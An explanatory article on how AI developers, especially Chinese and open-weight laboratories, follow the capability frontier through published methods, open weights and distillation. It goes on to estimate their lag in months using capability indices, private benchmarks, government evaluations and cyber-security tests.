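# Fast-follower strategies for catching up to frontier AI capability

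## What does it mean to follow the AI frontier?

In artificial intelligence, a fast follower is a developer that aims to match the most capable models after a short delay by reusing what the leading laboratories have worked out instead of discovering everything itself. These are large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of data to write text and computer code and, increasingly, to operate other software. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build the strongest ones, so almost anyone else who wants a comparable model starts behind.

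The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any model has reached at a given date. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, compares the laboratory's best V4 model with two publicly released models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro. It finds the V4 model slightly weaker on reasoning tests and estimates that it trails the frontier by roughly three to six months. Such comparisons normally use public models, mostly because outsiders know very little about the systems that companies run only in-house, a limitation that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. A leading laboratory may well have a stronger model that nobody else can test.

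### How developers build a frontier model

A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, also called parameters. These are numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the next. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the V4 models, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Training adjusts the weights slightly each time the model's output misses a target.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict each token (a word or fragment of a word) in web pages, papers and code from the tokens before it. Developers trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens this way. Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and much else. It is awkward to use because it treats an instruction as text to complete, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. For example, it may well respond to a quiz question with another question.

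Post-training makes the base model useful. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) sorts the usual steps by what each teaches. Supervised fine-tuning teaches form by training the model on instructions paired with good answers. Preference tuning teaches taste by having people rank several answers to the same prompt and shifting the model towards the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches judgement. The model attempts problems, a program checks the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones.

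*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a clean public example of that last step. For each problem, a base model wrote 16 attempts. A rule compared the final answer with the known solution or, for programming tasks, ran the code against tests. Training then made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. It included no demonstrations of how to reason. Over 10,400 rounds of training, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

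Pre-training depends mostly on chips and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training needs less computing but much more labour, because people have to write examples, rank answers, and build problems and checkers for them, though developers now get some of this material from other models.

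The leading companies rarely publish a full account of a training run, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has done so for a much smaller run than theirs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters. Pre-training on 5.5 trillion tokens and two short follow-up stages took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Post-training took about nine more days. At $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is $2.75 million.

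Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it took, counted in FLOP. Olmo 3's pre-training took about 10²⁴ FLOP, using the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, the earlier OpenAI reasoning model. The largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶, according to the Safety Report figure cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

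Olmo's $2.75 million excludes the cost of research. The team had already developed its training recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the 56 days cover little more than applying it to the larger model. Epoch AI finds that experiments use most of the compute at AI companies in general. These experiments produce methods, which include the design of the network, the mix and order of the data, settings such as how far each step moves the weights, and the way to score an attempt. A frontier model therefore requires compute, data, skilled people and methods. Methods differ from the other three because a laboratory spends chip-hours and salaries to develop them but can then describe them in a single document.

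### What a follower can reuse

Every follower uses published methods. For example, DeepSeek had described the reinforcement-learning procedure behind R1 in an earlier paper on mathematical reasoning, and Verma, working with one or a few chips, could run it with several refinements that other groups had published since. A published method saves the follower experiments and researchers' time, but the follower still has to carry out the training run with its own chips and data. Sometimes a follower can start just from knowing that something works, as when several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's release of o1. The knowledge lag is the delay between a leader's use of a method and a follower's ability to use it.

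Open weights save a follower more, because starting from someone else's weights lets it skip pre-training, the largest single block of compute and data (47 of the 56 days in Olmo's case). Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V4. Outsiders can reach a closed model such as GPT-5.4 only through its developer's service, if at all. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one that takes in text and returns text by a hidden procedure.

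A follower that downloads open weights gets a finished model but not the means of making the next one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents six models together with their data and training history, notes that developers of open-weight models rarely release the data, intermediate states and decisions behind them. Ettinger and colleagues call a release "fully open" only when it includes all of these. The follower can post-train the weights as much as it likes, but to get a better base model it has to wait for another release or learn to build one.

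Followers can also use the outputs of stronger models through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on what another model, the teacher, produces. DeepSeek used R1 to teach several smaller models with about 800,000 examples. One student, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, scored 72.6% on AIME, against 79.8% for R1 itself. It reused both weights from the Chinese company Alibaba and outputs from R1, a common combination. Distillation mainly replaces post-training data, meaning answers that people would otherwise have to write and part of the trial and error through which a model finds good solutions on its own.

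In the strict sense of distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible next token, not only from the teacher's text. Open weights give access to those probabilities. Closed models' services usually return little besides text, so "distilling" a closed model mostly means training on its written answers. The leading companies also distil their own flagship models into smaller, cheaper versions. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of frontier developers, distinguishes that authorised use from copying by outsiders.

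A follower still has to obtain chips for whatever training remains and for its own experiments. How much compute it needs to keep pace is contested.

### Holding a lag, closing the gap, overtaking

People who say that a laboratory is "catching up" can mean quite different things. Write F(t) for the frontier's capability at date t. If a follower's best model today has capability F(t − L), then it stands where the frontier stood L months ago, and L is its backward-looking lag. (How long the follower will need to reach today's frontier is another quantity, the forward-looking lag, which nobody can measure in advance.)

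- **Holding a fixed lag** means keeping L constant. This already demands as much progress as the leaders make, only later.
- **Closing the gap** means making L smaller, so the follower has to move faster than the leaders did. One that cuts its lag from six months to three over a year has covered fifteen months of frontier progress in twelve.
- **Overtaking** means having a model better than F(t) as the leaders had left it. The follower is then the frontier, and L no longer describes anything.

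Holding the lag steady and closing it are easy to confuse because the lag fluctuates. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in which a frontier laboratory turns research into a much better model and jumps ahead, then others identify the advance, reverse-engineer it, and close in. Anyone who looks only at the second half of the cycle will think the gap is about to vanish. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observes that every four to six months a new open-weight model prompts claims that open models are closer to the frontier than ever. An average over several cycles is a better guide. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at about four months for January to May 2026.

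Reuse can keep a follower's lag from growing, or shrink it, but reuse alone cannot put the follower ahead, because a leader already had whatever is being reused. Distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Likewise, the inventor of a published method already has it. Epoch AI also concludes that, of the ways a laboratory with little compute can try to compete, only developing better algorithms and data faster than the leaders gives it a chance of passing them.

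The same reasoning implies a minimum lag. Even a follower that completely understood a new method on the day the leader's model came out would still have to train its own model, which takes three months in Epoch AI's illustration, and the leader would keep working during those months. Reuse could plausibly cut the lag from a year to a few months, but not to zero unless the leaders stall.

This holds less firmly when there is more than one leader. A follower could combine one company's published idea with another's weights and a third's outputs, and the result might beat each of its sources. DeepSeek did something similar in-house for V4, training separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilling them into a single model. But finding a combination that works takes research, and the follower has to pay for the experiments, so if it got ahead this way, it would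 have done so partly through its own invention. A follower with more compute than the leaders could also pass them by running their recipe at a larger scale, but its lead would then come from compute, which most followers are short of.

In practice, followers develop new methods as well as reusing existing ones. V4 has a new design for handling long inputs, which cuts the computation per token to 27% of its predecessor's when the input is a million tokens long. Copying still matters to a laboratory that wants to pass the leaders, because passing them is easier from close behind, but copying alone cannot put it ahead.

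### Who starts behind

Chinese laboratories are the best-known followers. Export controls restrict their supply of advanced chips, and China's own chip production is behind. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Chinese companies also make most of the open-weight models that people now compare with the frontier, a position Meta's Llama models used to hold, as Lambert notes. The labels "Chinese" and "open-weight" therefore overlap a good deal, but some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

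Smaller companies and non-profits elsewhere can't afford enough chips. Not all of them are trying to follow the frontier. A company can post-train an open-weight model for one industry without trying to improve its general capability, and some laboratories compete on price instead.

National programmes find it harder to settle for that, since a government that funds a model usually wants an alternative to the foreign ones. Apertus, which Swiss public institutions trained and released in 2025, illustrates the gap between them. In a comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, its 70-billion-parameter version scored 36.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Alibaba's Qwen 3, with fewer than half the parameters, scored 95.4%. Qwen 3 had been trained in long step-by-step reasoning, whereas the Apertus model had only been tuned to follow instructions, so much of the difference probably comes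 from post-training, the stage where reuse is cheapest.

Multinational projects are so far mostly proposals, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Several governments would pool money, chips and researchers to build advanced models together. Such a project would start without an earlier model, a working team or a tested training recipe, while private laboratories kept advancing. It would have to close most of a large gap before it could try to stay close behind them.

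## How many months behind have the followers been?

OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in December 2024, beat Microsoft's Phi-4, then the best downloadable model, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI found a 29-point difference on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. Neither figure measures how many months behind Phi-4 was, because that depends on how quickly the leading models had made the same gains. To estimate the lag in months, analysts need a capability score for each model, the dates when frontier models reached each score, and a rule for when two models count as equal. Analysts make different choices on all three, and their estimates for a single model can be a year or more apart.

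### One score from many benchmarks

Most of the estimates below use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single capability score for each model. A plain average of benchmark results would be a poor substitute because benchmarks differ in difficulty, nobody runs every model on every benchmark, and an old benchmark stops separating the best models once they all score near 100%.

The ECI gets around this with item response theory, a technique from educational testing. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains it in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Each model has one hidden capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope, a, which sets how sharply scores rise around that point. The predicted score is

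1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

With a slope of 0.1, for example, a model ten points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 73%. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the observed ones. It can then estimate a model's capability from results on only some of the benchmarks.

The formula depends only on the differences between C and D, so the scale needs two fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It estimates the margin of error by refitting the index on random samples of the benchmark results. The margin is often two or three points either way, which is wide compared with the gaps people want to measure.

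New benchmark results can also change the scores of old models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 by 7.8 points in the data Epoch AI used in May 2026, and by 10.7 points in the data it used in September. A change of a point or two between editions of the index therefore means very little.

### From points to months

A backward-looking lag is rarely a single exact number, because the frontier rises in steps and seldom includes a model with the same score as the follower's. But the frontier models that score just below and just above the follower give a range for the lag. For example, Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3 in the September data. The frontier reached 156.2 with GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February and 158.6 with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. K3's lag at launch was therefore between 4.4 months, the time since GPT-5.4 Pro, and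 5.3 months, the time since GPT-5.3 Codex.

The alternative is to fit a line through the frontier models and find where it crosses the follower's score. Epoch AI's line reaches K3's score of 157.3 around 10 February, which makes K3's lag 5.1 months. An analyst can also fit a second line through the follower's models and measure the distance between the two. scaling01 prefers this method because it smooths out the timing of individual releases and shows whether the gap is growing. But a sudden change of pace, which may be what is in dispute, barely moves the line.

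When a lag is measured against the model with the nearest score, a difference of one or two points can change it by a year. DeepSeek-V2 came out in May 2024 with a score of about 125. Epoch AI treated it as equal to GPT-4, which scored 126 and was then 14 months old. If DeepSeek-V2 had scored two points higher, it would have matched Claude 3 Opus, which was two months old. The problem was worst in those years because GPT-4 held the top position for about a year. The lead has since changed hands 17 times, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

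The lag depends just as much on how fast the frontier moves. If a follower is g points behind and the frontier has been rising by s points a year, the backward-looking lag is roughly g/s years. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A seven-point gap was therefore a lag of 14 months at the old speed and is a lag of six months at the new one, so a follower's lag, measured in months, can halve even if it gets no closer in capability.

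The forward-looking lag depends on how fast the follower improves from now on. It equals the backward-looking lag if both follower and leader keep improving at the leader's earlier pace. If the leader speeds up and the follower does not, the backward-looking lag will look short for a while, because it measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level.

### Open-weight models: a year, three months, four months

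In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, as TIME reported.

Epoch AI measured the lag again in October 2025, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each level of the index, it measured how long the best open-weight model took to catch up to the frontier, counting a model as caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. The average gap from January 2023 to October 2025 was about three months (3.5 in the detailed results, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3), or seven ECI points.

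Much of the apparent fall in the lag from twelve months to three comes from the choice of which frontier model to call a follower's equal. The two studies cover some of the same models. Under the later study's rules, Llama 3.1 405B had matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then the leading model and only a month old. But the frontier had risen by about four points in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Llama's margin of error covered both, so it could accurately be described as equal to either.

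The latest of these estimates, Epoch AI's average lag of four months, covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better, meaning that the open model beat it in at least 5% of the random samples. The average score gap over those days was eight points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

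That 5% rule favors the follower, and the noisier the scores are, the more easily a weaker model counts as equal. If the open model has to score higher outright, the average lag rises to six months. Dividing the eight-point gap by the frontier's gain of 14 points a year gives almost seven months. Six months is probably the better estimate of the lag for open-weight models in the first half of 2026. The change from three months to four doesn't show that the gap grew, because Epoch AI averaged over score levels in the first study and over days in the second.

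### Chinese models: seven months on average

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, according to Epoch AI. The lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months, peaking in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. Epoch AI again measured the lag for each day, but here it counted two models as equal only if their scores were within one point.

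Over nearly the same period, open-weight models lagged by an average of three months and Chinese models by seven, even though the two groups largely overlap. Part of the difference is real. Meta's Llama was the strongest open-weight model in the summer of 2024, several points ahead of any Chinese model, which shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one. Closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, also count only towards the Chinese figure.

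The rules for a tie probably account for more of the difference between the open-weight and Chinese lags. In the October 2025 data, Llama 3.1 405B scored two points less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which counted as a tie under the rule for open-weight models but would not have under the rule for Chinese ones. Tightening the rule in the 2026 study added two months to the lag by itself. Now that Llama is no longer the leading open-weight model, the two lags should be about the same when measured the same way.

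Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries covers models only through December 2025. The table uses Epoch's September 2026 data to provide a longer series. For each model that set a new ECI record from September 2024 to February 2026, the table lists the first Chinese model with an equal or higher score. Near ties do not count.

| Frontier model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Released | Months later |
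|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Jul 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Jul 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 6.0 |
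| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 5.3 |

The average lag is 6.5 months, close to Epoch AI's figure of seven. Individual rows depend on differences of a point or less, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single row. The last rows also slightly understate the lag, because the table includes only models that a Chinese laboratory has already matched. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, was still unmatched on 1 September, almost six months later.

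### Did Kimi K3 catch up?

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Moonshot planned to release the weights on 27 July, so the lag for open-weight models is 11 days longer than the lag for Chinese models.

The day after the launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had caught up with models that had defined the American frontier weeks earlier. It relied on Arena, which ranks models in blind comparisons and placed K3 above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made the same case in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that the gap had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks", whereas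 the conventional wisdom had put the best Chinese models six to eight months behind (quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). A speaker on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) said more cautiously that the gap was much smaller than people had thought and might be narrowing.

Moonshot's own results seem to support the strong version. Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The three American models were between one and seven weeks old. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested either vision or agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps with software tools. There were no tests of long documents and hardly any serious mathematics. These benchmarks can show that K3 is about as good at coding as the American models, but they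 are too narrow to show that it is as good in general.

K3 came third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The nearest-model method gives a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, or five to seven weeks, and fitted lines for the two countries give 2.9 months. Fedasiuk's "weeks" is a fair reading of this index. However, Artificial Analysis sets each test's weight by hand, and agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the total. The index also treats easy and hard tests alike. scaling01 thinks it measures everyday usefulness more than general capability.

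The lag is much longer when measured with the ECI. Using early results, scaling01 estimated K3's score at 155.5 and its lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 months with fitted lines. Those results included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. By September K3's score had risen to 157.3, but it was still between the same two American models, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months did not change. The 90% interval for that score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. On Epoch AI's trend line, those two scores correspond to lags of about seven and three months, both longer than "a matter of weeks".

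K3 had therefore caught up, or nearly caught up, on coding and agent tasks, which bring in much of the leading companies' revenue. It still trailed in general capability, as far as one index can measure that. The dispute is mostly about whether "the frontier" means coding and agent tasks or general capability, and commentators who switch between the two without saying so are overclaiming.

To estimate the forward-looking lag, scaling01 projected when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. The model had no official ECI score, so scaling01 converted a score from Anthropic's own version of the index and got 161. Moonshot and Z.ai, the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories, would match that score in the last days of December 2026, 8.6 and 8.8 months after the launch. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gives March 2027, a lag of 11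 months.

These forecasts extend straight lines through a handful of models per company, and the range for Z.ai alone runs from 6.6 to 12.5 months. The target also moved when Epoch AI refitted the index, which raised the leading models' scores. The main step is still simple to check, since K3 was 5.5 points short of 161 in July, and at Moonshot's rate of 13.8 points a year that takes just under five months. A recent speed-up by the leaders would explain why the forward-looking lag is eight or nine months while the backward-looking one is about five. Anthropic has been gaining 25 points a year in scaling01's figures when Mythos Preview is included.

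### Stable, shrinking or growing?

On 1 September 2026 the best Chinese models on the ECI were Kimi K3 at 157.3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at 156.4 and an August update of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 155.2. K3 was also the best open-weight model. The top model overall was Fable 5, at 162.5. Two days later OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored at 167. This widened the gap between K3 and the top model from about five points to nearly ten.

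By 3 September, the backward-looking lag had grown to between 6.0 and 6.9 months, because the frontier had passed K3's score of 157.3 in February or March and the data contained no better Chinese model. (The data include no score for GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model, so the true lag could be lower.) Astra did not affect this lag, but it increased the distance still to cover. If Chinese models improve from K3's level at the frontier's usual 14 points a year, they will reach Astra's score of 167 in late March 2027, almost seven months after Astra.

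The lag in months has shrunk since 2023, but nearly all of the reduction came before February 2025. Chinese laboratories took 14 months to match GPT-4 and about four to match o1-mini. Since February 2025, the lag on the ECI has ranged from roughly four to nine months with no clear trend. It rose to up to nine months for the frontier models of spring and summer 2025, then fell to between five and seven for those of the following winter. The gap in ECI points was about three when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about five after K3 and almost ten after Astra. Followers have kept pace with a frontier that moves more than twice as fast as it did in 2023, but they have not been closing in on it.

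Other measures show a steadier decline. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, reports that the best open-weight model's lag on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 3.4 months with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. SemiAnalysis measured how long open models took to match the models that opened each period of AI development, using tests typical of that period. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 and 6 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the first models that worked reliably as agents. SemiAnalysis describes this as a halving with each period, but a fall from 8.5 to 6 months is well short of that, and three periods are weak evidence of a trend.

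These measures lean towards coding and agent work, where K3 was also strongest, so the lag on them can shrink while the ECI lag does not. One explanation scaling01 considers is that followers train hardest for the best-known public tests. Consistent with this, *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The American government's testing centre likewise put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift*.

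## Do the headline figures understate the gap?

The questions in a public benchmark are on the internet, so a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident. One way to check the short estimates is to measure the lag again with questions developers haven't seen. The analysis of 17 benchmarks did this with nine public tests, eight private ones and about 110 separate measurements of the gap. It found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

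### Private tests roughly double the lag

For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measure the time from when a closed model first crosses a threshold to when an open-weight model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed thresholds on several benchmarks on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, which gives a gap of 4.3 months on each of those benchmarks. A pair of models counts only once per benchmark, however many thresholds it shares. The analysts date each gap by the open model's release, so that gaps nobody has closed yet don't distort the recent figures.

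On both the public and private tests, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The two sets share no benchmarks, so the common trend is some evidence that the growth is real. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) had earlier suggested the same, based on one of the private tests, WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had matched the advance that OpenAI's first reasoning models made on WeirdML, whereas on the ECI a Chinese open-weight model matched o1 in about seven months.

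Several features of the method make the gap look longer than it is. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky score. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, and the companies behind closed models may have seen ARC-AGI questions when testers sent them through the companies' services. Either could have raised closed models' scores on tests treated as private.

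A model that makes a large jump can also add several gaps at once, some of them for low thresholds that closed models passed long before. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had an official score of about 40% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, it would probably add gaps of about five months for the higher thresholds and eight or nine for the lower ones. V4 Pro would be about five months behind on that test, but the average gap would be longer. Eight to ten months is therefore probably too long an estimate of how far behind the best open-weight models are.

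Large jumps lengthen the gap on both public and private tests, so they don't easily explain the difference between the two. But the tests also differ in what they measure, since all three benchmarks that the analysts classify as reasoning are private. Open-weight models could be doing worse on those benchmarks because they are weaker at reasoning, whether or not they were trained on public questions.

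### Two American government evaluations

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April 2026 and found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

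DeepSeek's technical report estimates a lag of three to six months, not two. It also compares V4's reasoning with that of models from roughly half a year earlier, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). DeepSeek's benchmark scores alone suggest a smaller lag than the company itself estimated.

CAISI uses a simpler version of the formula behind the ECI to give each model a single score. This version uses results on individual questions and treats them all as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

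The table gives the results behind those scores, together with CAISI's later results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Subject | Held out? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Software | Yes | 44% | 42% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Mostly | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber security | No | 32% | 39% | 46% | 71% |
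| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | No | 74% | 75% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Science | No | 74% | 75% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | No | 90% | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | No | 97% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | No | 96% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | No | 96% | 98% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 33 points or more on the first three benchmarks and by 7 or less on the other six. Part of that contrast arises because scores can't exceed 100%. GPT-5.5's error rate is less than half of V4 Pro's on both GPQA Diamond and PortBench, and by that measure the two gaps are similar. Opus 4.6 is a more informative comparison, because V4 Pro is within a point of it on GPQA Diamond and beats it on all three mathematics tests, but trails it by 16 points on PortBench, where a model must rewrite a command-line program in another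 programming language and pass hidden tests.

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag warrants caution, partly because of how it weights its benchmarks. It gives each of its five subjects equal weight, so the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro does worst make up half the total. ARC-AGI-2 alone accounts for a fifth, as does CTF-Archive-Diamond, where CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the problems and estimated its results on the rest. A suite with one more science test and no puzzles might well have produced a shorter lag.

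Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also restricts chip sales to China. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad.

Another objection concerns the test conditions. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI scored Opus 4.6 at 63% and GPT-5.5 at 79%, while the official scores are about 69% and 85%. The analysts who made the 17-benchmark comparison were reluctant to use CAISI's scores for this reason. CAISI also limits how many tokens a model may use on a task, and a tight limit could hurt some models more than others. But it gave every model the same token limit and tools, so its scores are safer to compare with each other than with anyone else's.

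CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a shorter lag of six months, placing GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The fall from eight months to six is weak evidence that followers were catching up. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within the margin of error of each other on every shared benchmark outside cyber security, and GLM-5.2 was clearly better only at cyber tasks. The results for GLM-5.2 also include a new cyber benchmark and no ARC-AGI-2 score, so the change in tests probably accounts for part of the two-month fall.

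### Cyber security

More groups have measured the lag in cyber security than in most fields, because a model that can attack computer networks is dangerous once anyone can download it. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested closed models for this ability since 2023. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. The institute had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

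The lower end of the new range comes from 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The upper end comes from simulated networks in which a model has to complete a long chain of steps by itself. On one of these, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the cyber frontier even when it was released.

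UK AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had just made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen. In the next test, Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which takes the figure from the institutes' chart. On the 32-step network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 finished the whole exercise once in ten attempts, while the two best models had finished it six and seven times.

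These gaps measure capability at a single point in time, and they look large partly because the leaders had only recently widened their lead. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 scored 38%, not far above K3's 32%. The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other. The institutes also based their estimate of K3's overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone, because K3's hosting limited which tests they could run.

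Z.ai narrowed the gap again in August with GLM-5.3, although how much depends on the test. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports the company's own, unverified scores, in which GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8% on the CyberGym benchmark) but scored only 54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes a later test by Anthropic, in which GLM-5.3 succeeded fully in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview in April, so Z.ai had nearly matched it on that measure in under five months.

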